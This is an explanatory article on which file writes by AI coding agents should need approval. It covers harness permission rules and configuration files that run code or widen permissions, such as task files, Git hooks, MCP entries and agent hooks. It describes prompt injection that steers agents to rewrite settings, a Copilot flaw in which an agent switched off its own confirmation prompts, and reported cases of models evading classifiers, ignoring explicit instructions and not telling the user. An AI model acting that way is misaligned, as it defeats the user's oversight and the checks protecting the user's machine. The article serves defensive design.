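# Protected configuration paths in AI coding agents: which file writes should need approval

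## How coding agents write files and ask for approval

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by calling tools in a loop. The developer states a goal in ordinary words. *Understand AI agents*, in the documentation for Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), gives the example of adding validation to a form. The agent finds the form, reads the code and tests around it, changes the files and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent repeats the process. GitHub Copilot works this way inside VS Code, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents of the same kind. An agent's workspace is the project folder in which the developer has told it to work.

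The language model in a coding agent can only produce text, as Kasper (2026) points out in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, carries out the actions. To run a project's tests, for example, the model outputs a short structured message containing the name of a terminal tool and the command to run. The harness validates the message, starts the process, captures the output and adds it to the next prompt, from which the model produces its next message. One user request may set off many such rounds.

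When an agent edits a file, the model proposes the edit and the harness makes it. Because the harness can also block the edit, rules about files naturally belong there. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code itself, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits.

### One edit, step by step

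A file-write tool is a tool through which the model creates, changes, moves or deletes files. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, contains a small worked repair. A user reports a syntax error in a Python file, `primes.py`. The model first requests a view of that path, and the harness returns the contents with line numbers. Line 19, the start of a loop, lacks its final colon. The model then sends a second call with the path, the exact old text, and the new text with the colon in place. (For a new file it would send a path and the full contents.)

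At this point the harness holds a path and some text, and nothing on disk has changed. A harness with permission rules now compares the call with them, and there are three possible outcomes:

- **Allow:** the harness carries out the call without asking anyone.
- **Ask:** the harness stops and shows the call to the user, who decides.
- **Deny:** the harness refuses the call.

Claude Code settles conflicts between rules by checking deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, however broad or narrow the rule is. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies every command of Amazon's `aws` tool blocks even the one listing command that a narrower rule allows. Permission modes, which are session-wide settings for what the agent may do without asking, also affect the result. Products use different terms for these rules. In VS Code's settings for terminal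 commands, the value `false` means that a command requires approval, not that it is blocked, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

If the outcome is allow, or the user says yes, the harness searches the file for the old text. If it finds exactly one match, it makes the replacement, saves the file and reports success to the model, which either continues working or writes its closing explanation. Otherwise, it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. A Claude Code user who says no can add a comment, which the harness passes to the model as the reason before work continues. In the main conversation, refusing without a comment stops the turn.

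Users can usually inspect a tool call before approving it. VS Code's *Use tools with agents* recommends expanding the tool details, reading the inputs, and then choosing a one-time option such as Allow Once. Other options approve more than the one call. In Claude Code, "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same repository, while the equivalent answer for file changes lasts until the session ends. VS Code may offer to approve a whole folder, specifically the nearest enclosing Git repository, which is often the entire project.

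Strictly speaking, approval is a decision to permit one action, made before the action happens. Auto-approval is a rule or mode that lets later actions run without asking anyone, so the user who enables it has not reviewed the writes that follow.

The call has the same form for a trivial write as for a consequential one. Whether it adds a colon to `primes.py` or rewrites the editor's settings, the path and content are both strings. Anthropic's guide advises developers to validate file paths and implement permission checks, but leaves them to decide what to check for. To treat the two writes differently, a harness must use the path, the new text, or other information about the session.

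### Approval before the write, review after it

Many products also show the user what the agent has changed and offer a way to undo it. This is not approval, because the agent has already made the changes. In Copilot sessions in the VS Code editor, the agent's edits appear as "pending" review, with buttons labelled Keep and Undo. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, pending edits are already on disk when the user reviews them, so an application or test that starts at that moment uses the new version. Keep clears the pending mark, and Undo restores the old text.

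GitHub wrote in *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* that, in the 2025 version of VS Code, the keep option "does nothing" by the time the user is asked whether to keep a change. The change is already in the file, so any process that watches the file for updates could have picked it up.

An approval prompt blocks a file write until someone answers. VS Code has a separate setting where users list file patterns, and edits to matching files need confirmation before the editor saves them. The VS Code security guide states, "Approving an edit and accepting its result are separate decisions."

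Reviewing an edit after it is made is often soon enough to catch a bad line in a source file. The developer reads the diff (a line-by-line comparison of old and new), presses Undo, and loses a minute. But Undo only restores text. Even a checkpoint, VS Code's snapshot of the affected files from before a request, cannot reverse completed terminal commands, network requests or deployments. If a program reads the changed file and acts on it before the developer undoes the edit, Undo will not reverse what the program did.

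The list of pending edits is also incomplete because it includes only changes from supported edit tools, not changes the agent made through a script or shell command. The user has to find those in the version control system, usually Git, which records successive versions of a project.

### Why ordinary edits pass and shell commands wait

By default, Claude Code used to require approval for every file write and every shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this meant a user could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the prompts and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they accept. The 93% figure alone does not prove inattention, since most of what an agent proposes in a normal session is presumably fine.

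If an agent must ask for approval less often, the prompts for edits inside the project are the obvious ones to remove. An edit changes text in a known folder, a diff shows exactly what changed, and version control can restore a tracked file's earlier text. A shell command may delete a remote branch or alter a production database, and restoring the project's files would not undo either.

Anthropic followed this reasoning in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. In the company's first description of the design, file writes inside the project skipped that review because they were "reviewable via version control", while most shell commands and web requests went to the reviewer. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans start in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default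 in Claude Code* (2026).

Other products require approval for different actions. VS Code has a single tool that can run any terminal command, so the editor evaluates each command separately. By default, common read-only commands run automatically, while risky ones such as `rm` and `del`, which delete files, require approval. Under Codex's default preset in VS Code, the agent edits workspace files and runs routine local commands without asking, but asks before it uses the internet or touches anything outside the workspace.

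The case for letting agents edit files without approval assumes that an edit does nothing until somebody chooses to run the code, and that a person will have looked at the edit by then. Both assumptions are reasonable for most source files, though less so when an agent runs the tests after its own edit. They fail for files that a program reads and acts on automatically. A workspace often contains a few such files, which tell the editor, the version-control system or the agent what to run and what to permit.

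### Where an unwanted write comes from

An agent reads much material that its user did not write, some of it through MCP servers. These programs give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents* lists databases and APIs (interfaces to other software) among the things they connect to. With GitHub's server, for example, a user can ask what an issue (a bug report on a project's page) is about. The model calls the tool that fetches issues, the server returns the text, and the harness adds it to the conversation. Some MCP servers run on the developer's own machine, where a command in a configuration file starts them.

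Suppose a stranger wrote the issue and, below the bug description, added a paragraph telling any AI agent to drop its task and change the project's settings. This is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads steers it away from what its user asked. GitHub explains that VS Code sends the user's request and the tool's output in separate fields, but the service behind the model combines them into a single text. The model is supposed to treat the request as instructions and the output as data, but nothing in the combined text forces it to. GitHub's tester found that leading models of 2025 could be misled this way. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* warns that any file an agent pulls into its context could, in theory, carry an injection.

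Agents also make wrong calls for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's engineers describe agents that understood the goal but went further than the user would have approved, and agents that mistook a shared resource for a private one. They also mention the possibility of a model pursuing a goal of its own, which they said they did not currently see in practice. Their remedy in every case is to block the action, so a harness does not have to work out why a call is wrong to stop it.

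Workspace Trust applies at an earlier point, when an editor asks once whether a project folder may run its own configuration. If a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and answers no, the editor switches to a restricted mode. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, this mode disables agents, along with features such as tasks and debugging that can execute code from the project. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe Code, has a similar feature called trusted folders, which determ​ines whether the agent loads configuration from the current directory, according to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*.

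The trust question concerns the folder as the developer found it. In VS Code, an agent can work only after the developer has agreed to trust the folder, so the editor already trusts the folder when the agent writes to it. MCP servers configured in the workspace inherit that trust and can start without a second prompt. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a process can read, write or reach. In VS Code, it restricts shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in write tools, which depend on the permission check.

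The harness therefore has to determine, between the model's call and the save, whether to ask for approval. Asking about every path would bring back the interruptions that Anthropic set out to remove, while asking about none would treat a change to the editor's startup instructions the same as the colon edit in `primes.py`. The middle course is to designate protected paths, which are files or folders that the harness treats more strictly than ordinary project files. Somebody then has to decide which workspace paths an agent may write without confirmation.

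## Configuration files that cause programs to run

Whether a write needs confirmation depends on what happens after the save. Once the agent has added the missing colon to `primes.py`, the file sits on disk until somebody runs it. But if the agent adds an entry to the editor's task list, the editor may run that entry the next time the folder opens, without asking the user again. Opening the folder is an execution trigger, an event that causes a program to act on a file's content. Other triggers include saving a file and making a commit.

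Whether a configuration file causes a program to run depends on both the file and the software that reads it, so the file name alone is not enough to tell. VS Code's task file, `.vscode/tasks.json`, does nothing on a machine where no program reads it. But Zed, another editor, also reads it. Zed lists VS Code's task and debugging files among the project files that its restricted mode holds back, which implies that it applies them once the user trusts the project.

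These files also differ in their effects. Some make a program run (execution), some change what the agent may do without asking (wider permission), and others change only what the model reads, and so what it is likely to attempt (influence). Influence is by far the weakest, because whatever the model attempts must still pass the harness's checks.

### Files that name a command

*Integrate with External Tools via Tasks* describes VS Code's tasks as a way to run compilers, test scripts and linters (programs that check code for mistakes) from inside the editor. An entry in `tasks.json` consists mainly of a label, a type and a command. By default, the command runs only when the user picks the task from a menu, but with the run option `folderOpen`, it runs when the project folder opens.

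For years VS Code ran such automatic tasks in any trusted folder. VS Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) changed the default for `task.allowAutomaticTasks`, the setting that controls them, from "on" to "off". Under the new default, the editor still prompts the user once per workspace to allow automatic tasks, and the answer covers the whole workspace rather than an individual task. Based on that description, a developer who agrees in order to run a compiler that watches for changes also allows any automatic task an agent adds months later.

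VS Code's documents differ on where the setting for automatic tasks can be stored. The release notes mention only the user's personal settings, while the tasks guide allows either personal or workspace settings. Workspace settings are stored in a file in the same `.vscode` folder as the tasks. If the editor honours the value there, an agent that is allowed to write to that folder can turn on automatic tasks, which then run without asking the user.

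Debug configurations are stored in `launch.json`. According to Theia, an editor that can load VS Code extensions, these configurations can start arbitrary executables, run other tasks first and pass environment variables to the program. The user starts the debugging session deliberately but expects to step through their own program, and the file may name a different one.

A development container is a ready-made environment where a project's tools run isolated from the rest of the machine. Its configuration file, usually `.devcontainer/devcontainer.json`, can list commands to run when the container is first built or each time it starts. Most of these commands run inside the container, but the format also allows one that runs on the developer's own machine before the container exists.

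Shell start-up is easier to overlook. Many projects keep environment variables, such as service addresses, in a file called `.env`. VS Code warns that opening a terminal in a folder may cause the shell to load this file or run start-up scripts that refer to the current directory. Whether this happens depends on how the developer has configured the shell. Because of this risk, VS Code blocks terminals in untrusted folders by default.

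### Git hooks

Git's manual describes hooks as programs placed in a particular directory to trigger actions at certain points in Git's work. A team might use one to run a linter before each commit. By default, the directory is `hooks` inside `.git`, the hidden folder where Git keeps its records.

According to Git's manual, Git ignores a hook that lacks the executable bit, a file system marker that permits a file to run as a program. A tool that only saves text may not set this bit, so a new hook may not run, but an edit to an existing hook will usually leave the bit in place. The manual also describes a configuration variable, `core.hooksPath`, that changes the hooks directory. Teams use it to share hooks through the repository, so their hooks are stored at whatever path the team chose and look like ordinary project files. A write to Git's configuration can also point the variable to a previously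 ordinary folder, making Git look for hooks there.

Git does not track the contents of `.git`, so a change to a hook in the default location appears in no diff or commit, and Git cannot restore the old version. The usual reason for allowing an edit without approval, that it can be reviewed and undone, therefore does not apply. Cloning does not copy these hooks either, so a fresh clone contains no hooks from the project there, only the inactive samples that Git usually installs. An agent can add a hook after a developer has inspected the clone and decided to trust it.

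### Settings that choose the program

`.vscode/settings.json` mostly holds preferences such as indentation width, but some settings contain the path of an executable. VS Code gives linters as an example, along with `php.validate.executablePath`, which selects the program that checks PHP code. The editor or an extension will run whatever program is at that path. Linting and formatting can happen on every save, so the program may run within seconds without the user noticing.

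The diff for such a change shows one altered string and no command, so a reviewer looking for commands could easily miss it.

The settings file can also change what other files do. The VS Code tasks guide gives an example of a task that formats the current Python file, using the formatter path from a setting of the Python extension. Editing that setting in `settings.json` changes what the task runs without changing `tasks.json`, so a rule that protected only `tasks.json` would not cover that edit.

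### What Workspace Trust holds back

This classification can be checked against VS Code's restricted mode for untrusted folders, because its designers had to decide which features might run code from a folder. The mode disables or limits agents, tasks, debugging, the terminal, workspace settings and extensions. Users can still read and edit text. New folders now open in this mode by default, and a banner that lets the user grant trust has replaced the dialog shown at the start.

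In an untrusted workspace, VS Code ignores the workspace settings marked as requiring trust and applies the rest. Its developers judge each setting in `settings.json` separately, whereas a rule based on file path has to treat the whole file as either harmless or dangerous.

Nobody, including VS Code's own developers, has a complete list of the files that can cause code to run, because extensions also read the folder and act on it. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team said that, for this reason, the editor's core cannot determine exactly what trust enables (*VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks*, Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). He was answering critics after the security firm Jamf reported attackers hiding commands in task files, and his point is a fair defence of Workspace Trust. He also argued that turning automatic tasks off would still leave a user exposed after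 trusting a hostile folder.

Trust in VS Code applies to a folder's location and all its subfolders, even if the contents later change. VS Code grants it automatically in some managed environments, such as GitHub Codespaces.

JetBrains editors such as IntelliJ IDEA keep project settings in a folder called `.idea`. These settings can include run configurations, which specify what to launch, and a developer can set some of them to start when the project opens. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, the editors prompt the user to decide whether to trust it, and they have a safe mode for users who decline.

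### Files that configure the agent

Repositories now contain configuration files for coding agents. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar et al., 2026) compares Claude Code, Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and identifies eight kinds of configuration, from plain instructions to files that start programs.

The command that starts a local MCP server is stored in a file such as `.mcp.json` for Claude Code, `.cursor/mcp.json` for Cursor, or either `.vscode/mcp.json` or `.mcp.json` for VS Code. As with an automatic task, a program named in a project file runs on the machine. The server also returns text to the model, so the file can influence the model as well as run a program.

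Agent hooks run the user's code at set points in an agent's work. They share a name and a general idea with Git hooks but are otherwise unrelated. GitHub (2026) suggests using agent hooks to enforce policies, lint code automatically or block commands before they run. Adding a hook clearly causes code to run. Deleting a hook can matter just as much, because removing one that blocks dangerous commands widens the agent's permissions without adding any commands. A reviewer who checks only whether a change runs anything would approve that deletion.

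A project's Claude Code settings can include allow rules, and adding one may let a later tool call run without the approval it would otherwise need. It takes some knowledge to tell how much a rule permits. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `Bash(python:*)`, which looks like permission to use one tool. But the rule does not limit which Python program may run, and a Python program can do nearly anything the user's account can.

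Harness developers can make such files less dangerous by changing which settings the harness applies, so the same line may be dangerous in one version of a product and harmless in the next. Kapner and colleagues note that, according to Claude Code's documentation, projects have been unable to switch on the mode that bypasses permission prompts since version 2.1.257. They also had to withdraw 62 of their findings about rules for the `find` utility. Their scanner had counted a wildcard rule for `find` as a broad permission because `find` can run other programs, but Claude Code excludes those uses from what the wildcard approves.

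Several products combine general settings with hooks or MCP servers in one file. In the table by Galster and colleagues, Gemini's `.gemini/settings.json` holds all three, and Codex's `.codex/config.toml` holds settings and MCP servers. A harness that checks only the path cannot distinguish an edit that changes a preference from one that adds a command.

Instruction files, by contrast, are not executed. `AGENTS.md` is a text file that tells an agent how to build a project and which conventions to follow, and `CLAUDE.md` does the same for Claude Code. VS Code has automatically added an `AGENTS.md` in the workspace root to chat requests since *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). Like any other instructions, these files do not change the harness's rules. For example, forbidding file deletion in `AGENTS.md` does not block deletions, and permitting every command there does not remove the approval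 prompt.

Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` still deserve separate mention because their contents carry over between sessions. Text in a bug report reaches the model only if the agent reads that report, whereas text in `AGENTS.md` reaches every later session, and colleagues' agents too once someone commits the file. If the harness asks for approval before consequential actions, a person or a reviewing model has a chance to block what a planted instruction tells the agent to do. If it runs most commands without asking, anyone who can influence the agent through the file is close to being able to run commands themselves.

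A skill is a folder of reusable instructions for an agent. It may contain only text, or it may include scripts that the agent can run. It can also approve certain tools in advance. Kapner and colleagues report that in Claude Code this approval lasts until the user's next message.

### Ten paths compared

The table assumes the user has already trusted the folder. "Asked again" means that after the file is written, and before a program acts on it, the user is asked another question about the file's effect.

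| Path | Program that reads it | Trigger | Asked again? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code, Zed | The folder opens, or the user runs a task | Once per workspace for automatic tasks, by default in VS Code | Execution |
| `.vscode/settings.json` | VS Code and its extensions | A linter or other tool starts, often on save | No | Execution, if the setting selects a program |
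| `.vscode/launch.json` | VS Code, Zed | The user starts debugging | No, beyond the user's own command | Execution |
| `.devcontainer/devcontainer.json` | Development-container tools | The container is built or starts | Not for each command | Execution |
| `.env` | The user's shell, in some set-ups | A terminal opens | Depends on the shell | Execution, in some set-ups |
| `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Git | Someone commits | No | Execution |
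| `.vscode/mcp.json` | VS Code | The MCP server starts | Not separately | Execution and influence |
| `.github/hooks/*.json` | Copilot | A set point in the agent's work | No | Execution, or wider permission if an edit removes a check |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | A tool call, or a set point in the agent's work | No, where an allow rule applies | Wider permission, and execution through hooks |
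| `AGENTS.md` | Several agents | A session or chat request begins | No | Influence |

The "No" in the row for `launch.json` matters less than the one for `pre-commit`, because a person who starts the debugger has decided to run something, while a person who commits has only decided to save their work.

### Hard cases

`package.json` describes a JavaScript project and lists its dependencies. It may also hold named scripts for building or testing. VS Code detects these scripts and offers them as tasks, according to the VS Code tasks guide, but the user has to choose one. However, npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, automatically runs scripts with certain names during installation. A developer who types `npm install` to download dependencies may not realise that the same command runs a script from the project. The definition therefore covers these installation scripts but not most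 of the file.

If the agent runs the installation itself, the harness may prompt the user again, this time to approve the shell command. But that prompt shows only `npm install`, not the script that the agent wrote earlier.

Build scripts and test files are harder to classify. A test file is a program, and an agent that has just edited one will probably run it next. Some products let routine local commands run without a prompt, so nobody reviews the edited test before it runs. Read strictly, the definition covers every test file, and also ordinary source code, because tests import it. A rule that applied the definition this strictly would require approval for nearly every edit.

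A better criterion is whether people perform the triggering action in order to run code. They run tests to execute the project's code and start builds to execute the build script, but when they open a folder, save a file or make a commit, any code that runs is a side effect. By this criterion, the installation scripts in `package.json` belong with Git hooks, while its test script belongs with ordinary code. An agent can still do just as much harm through a bad test as through a bad task, but protection against bad tests has to come from controlling the command that runs them or sandboxing it.

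Whether writing a file causes code to run also varies with the developer's set-up. Some developers keep a local server running that reloads the program whenever a source file changes, and some extensions run tests on every save. On those machines, an edit to ordinary source code runs immediately. No list of file names could capture this, because it depends on what else is running.

In the last case, a configuration file can cause an editor to send data off the machine without running any code from the file. A file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, can give the web address of a schema, which describes the fields the file should contain. An editor that downloads schemas automatically will contact that address when it opens or checks the file, without asking the user. The address can include information such as text the agent copied from elsewhere in the project, so the request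 may leak data even though the agent gains no permission and the model reads nothing new.

This is a fourth effect, disclosure. It fits the definition, which requires only that a program acts, but a narrower definition about running commands would exclude it. It is also hard to cover with a list of paths, because almost any JSON file can name a schema. The natural place to fix it is the editor, which can refuse to fetch from unknown addresses or ask first.

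### How often repositories contain these files

Three studies from 2026 give some idea of how common the agent files are. Galster and colleagues examined 32,564 GitHub repositories that showed signs of organised engineering, had at least two contributors, dated from before 2024 and had been active since June 2025. In February 2026, 2,853 of them, just under 9%, contained configuration for at least one of the five products.

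Most of the configuration was text. Of the 2,853 repositories, 2,586 had instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, and many had nothing else. Only 158 had skills, and 47 of their 601 skills included a folder of scripts. For each of Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and Gemini, under a fifth of the repositories that used the product had either hooks or MCP servers. Settings files were similarly rare, except among the 175 Gemini repositories, where 62% had one.

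Kapner and colleagues report much higher figures. Among 2,660 repositories with an assembled agent set-up, 1,063 (40%) had MCP configuration and 533 (20%) had hooks or settings. But they searched for projects that advertise agent tooling, excluded 1,633 candidates that had only instruction files, and counted a set-up only if it had at least two kinds of component. Their percentages therefore describe keen users of these tools, and this selection probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than the months between them do.

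Kapner and colleagues also scanned the contents of the files. In 67 set-ups (2.5%), the settings gave the agent broad permission to run commands. In 260, an MCP entry named a package without fixing its version. Such an entry can later start different code without any write to the file, so approval of the original edit does not cover what runs later. The researchers counted settings declared in files and did not test whether any agent had loaded them or what happened if it did.

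Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched all of GitHub on 20 October 2025. They found about 141,000 matches for Claude Code's `.claude/` folder, 110,000 for `CLAUDE.md`, 98,300 for `.cursor/` and 37,500 for `AGENTS.md`. These are counts of matching files, not repositories, so one folder can account for many matches. The figures are also a year old, and the field changes quickly.

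None of the three studies aimed to count `tasks.json`, editor settings or Git hooks, and hooks in `.git` would never appear in a public repository. The counts are also a poor measure of danger, because an agent can create a file that the project never had. They are more useful for estimating how often a stricter rule would interrupt users. If few projects have agent hooks or MCP entries, few ordinary tasks should involve editing them, so prompts for those paths would be rare. Instruction files are common, and Galster and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers made small, frequent edits to them. A prompt for every change to `AGENTS.md` would appear far more often, and would control only the weakest of the effects.

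## The argument for requiring approval, and the objections to it

A developer who sets a harness to ask before shell commands, but not before edits, has decided that the agent may change text freely and may not run programs freely. An edit to a task file or a Git hook can get around that decision, because the command runs later, when no prompt appears. The argument for requiring approval has four premises:

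1. An agent may write something its user did not intend, because injected text steered it or because it made an error.
2. Where the harness auto-approves edits, the write takes effect before the user has agreed to it.
3. Programs act on some files without asking the user again, either by running a command or by widening what the agent may do.
4. The user chose to be asked before the agent runs commands or gains permissions.

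If all four hold, a write to one of those files needs the same consent that the command or the permission would have needed.

The argument applies the user's existing rule about commands to writes that have the same result, so it is only as strict as that rule. If a model reviewer approves or rejects shell commands in a session, it can do the same for these writes. If the user has already allowed the project's test command, adding a task that runs exactly that command needs no further approval. Premise 4 is false for a user who has turned off every prompt, so the argument gives that user no reason to want a prompt for writes to `tasks.json`.

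Both sides accept that agents sometimes make bad writes, but they disagree about whether this happens often enough to justify interrupting the user for approval. Prompts for agent hooks and MCP entries would be rare, so even a low rate of bad writes could justify them.

### How often injected text steers a coding agent

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the tests it ran on the model, gives success rates for prompt injection attacks in coding environments. An attack succeeds when the model follows the injected instruction as if the user had given it. The attacks came from Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its injections through automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and human insight. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios against an earlier set of models. Anthropic then ran it on the same scenarios against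 newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario, or 8,000 in all.

The table shows results for models using extended thinking, where they write out their reasoning before acting. The last two columns show results with added probes, which check tool output for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
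|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Against Opus 5 without probes, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of 8,000 attempts, or about 45. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about two-thirds of the 40 scenarios. It succeeded in only 13, three or four times each on average, and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 27. The risk therefore depends heavily on the situation in which the agent meets the text, and a low average doesn't guarantee a low risk in any particular situation.

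Small differences in the table mean little. For example, Shade broke more scenarios against Mythos 5 with the probes on than with them off, probably by chance. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is far too large to be chance.

Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive. Shade had been trained on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each, whereas a real attacker does not know the deployment and risks detection with repeated attempts. But Shade had been trained against older models, and an attacker trained against Opus 5 might do better. The results also do not separate writes to configuration files from other harmful actions, so 0.56% is not the rate at which an agent would rewrite its settings.

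### Whether better models make the rule unnecessary

If models now resist nearly all injected text, requiring approval for configuration writes may guard against a problem that has mostly gone away. Models' growing resistance to injection gives this objection some force. In 2025, GitHub's tester thought Claude Sonnet 4 was the best trained to resist injection of the models he tried, but he could still trick it reliably. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios.

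Anthropic got that result in a browser test with auto mode and its probes switched on. Without these safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The best evidence for the objection therefore comes from a system that reviews the agent's actions, which is what supporters of required approval want a harness to do for certain writes. Even a perfect score on 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of a little over 2% on similar ones.

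Attack results depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, as VentureBeat reported from the model's February 2026 system card. Shade later succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8, a newer model. The attacks and scenarios may have been harder, so this doesn't necessarily mean the newer model was weaker. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

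A harness also has to work with models other than the most resistant one. VS Code supports many models, including ones that run on the developer's own machine, and GitHub notes that each may behave differently. Anthropic's card indicates how much resistance varies between models, using a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and tool use, and the tests used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

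A write rule in the harness works the same way whichever model the user picks, while resistance to attack varies by model. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The chance was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. For OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, it ranged from 20.0% for Sol, the most capable, to 43.9% for Luna. Anthropic made all these measurements, which are not limited to coding. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

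Attackers can also plant one injection where many agents will read it. If it succeeded 0.56% of the time and ten thousand agents read it, about 56 would follow it. Real attacks may well succeed less often than Shade's, but the attacker does not need to choose a victim or try the same one twice.

Models continue to improve at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, though Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users least often of the models compared. Anthropic has since released two more models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to The Decoder, however, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

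Better resistance to injection narrows the case for requiring approval. As injections succeed less often, each approval prompt prevents less harm, so prompts become hard to justify for files that developers edit frequently, especially instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which only influence the model. Even a low success rate still justifies a prompt for an MCP entry or an agent hook, which rarely changes and can start a program.

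### Unintended actions without an attacker

Resistance to injection does not help when the agent goes wrong by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
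- using URL-shortening services to get past limits in its fetch tool

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

The company found similar behaviour when it monitored Opus 5 before release. In fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, the model tried to get around a safety classifier or a network restriction to achieve some version of the user's goal. In one case, after an automated check wrongly blocked a proposed code change, an intermediate version of the model ran the check locally to find which part of the input triggered it, so that it could work around the problem. In another, a near-final version used a command-line tool to fetch a web page despite explicit instructions not to. The model mentioned the rule in its written reasoning but argued that it did not apply, and did not tell the user that it had broken the rule.

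In several of these cases, the agent met a restriction while working on its task and looked for a way around it. None of the cases involved a write to a configuration file, but if the restriction is a deny rule or a hook in a file the agent can edit, the agent could get around it by editing that file. This can happen without an attacker, even when the agent is pursuing exactly the goal its user set.

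Models have improved less at following explicit constraints than at resisting injection. Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved less recklessly overall but ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the injection rate in the coding test fell by a factor of more than twelve.

### An agent that could turn off its own prompts

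All four premises hold for a flaw in GitHub Copilot, listed as CVE-2025-53773 in a public catalogue of security flaws. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described the flaw in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

Rehberger noticed that Copilot's agent mode could create and change files in the workspace without approval, writing the changes straight to disk. He then looked for VS Code features that depend on settings stored in the project folder. One such setting turned off every user confirmation. It was experimental, but the ordinary release of VS Code included it. An agent that changed this setting could then run shell commands and browse the web without asking.

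In his demonstration, text injected into a source file led the agent to make the change. VS Code applied the new value immediately, without asking the user. The user had left confirmations on, so the agent overrode the user's choice. The harness lacked a simple check for writes to the file that controlled its own confirmation prompts, and treated that file like any other in the project.

This write did more harm than one unapproved command could, because it removed the approval prompts for every later command. At one of those prompts, the user might have noticed that something was wrong.

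Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. The official CVE record, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), appeared on 12 August, 44 days after his report. Rehberger confirms that the August update fixed the flaw. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Rehberger credits a third researcher, Ari Marzouk, with finding it in parallel.

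Microsoft rated the severity 7.8 out of 10, or "High". It judged that the attack is simple and needs no account on the victim's machine, but does need some action by the user, such as asking the agent to work on a poisoned file. It gave the highest rating for harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's system. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported no known exploitation and rated the technical impact of a successful attack as total.

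The record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12, although Rehberger had demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, a different editor. Microsoft also classed the flaw as command injection, a category for programs that fail to filter special characters out of a command. That fits poorly with Rehberger's account, in which the fault was a missing approval.

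The record includes a version number for the fix but no explanation of the change. GitHub described the fix for VS Code, then available in the editor's preview edition, as requiring the user to confirm before the agent edits sensitive files, such as configuration files. The agent can still propose the same edit, but it must now ask the user before saving it.

### Why review afterwards does not replace approval

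GitHub deliberately designed edits to save immediately, because an agent builds up its changes across several files step by step. The user can see and undo every edit, so one might object that the user still has control, only a little later.

The answer depends on how soon a program acts on the file. In a related case, GitHub's tester had the agent change the settings that determine how an MCP server starts. VS Code reloaded the configuration right away, and a program opened on his machine before he could respond or look at the change. In Rehberger's case, the setting also took effect immediately, and the agent could keep working while the user was still reading the diff.

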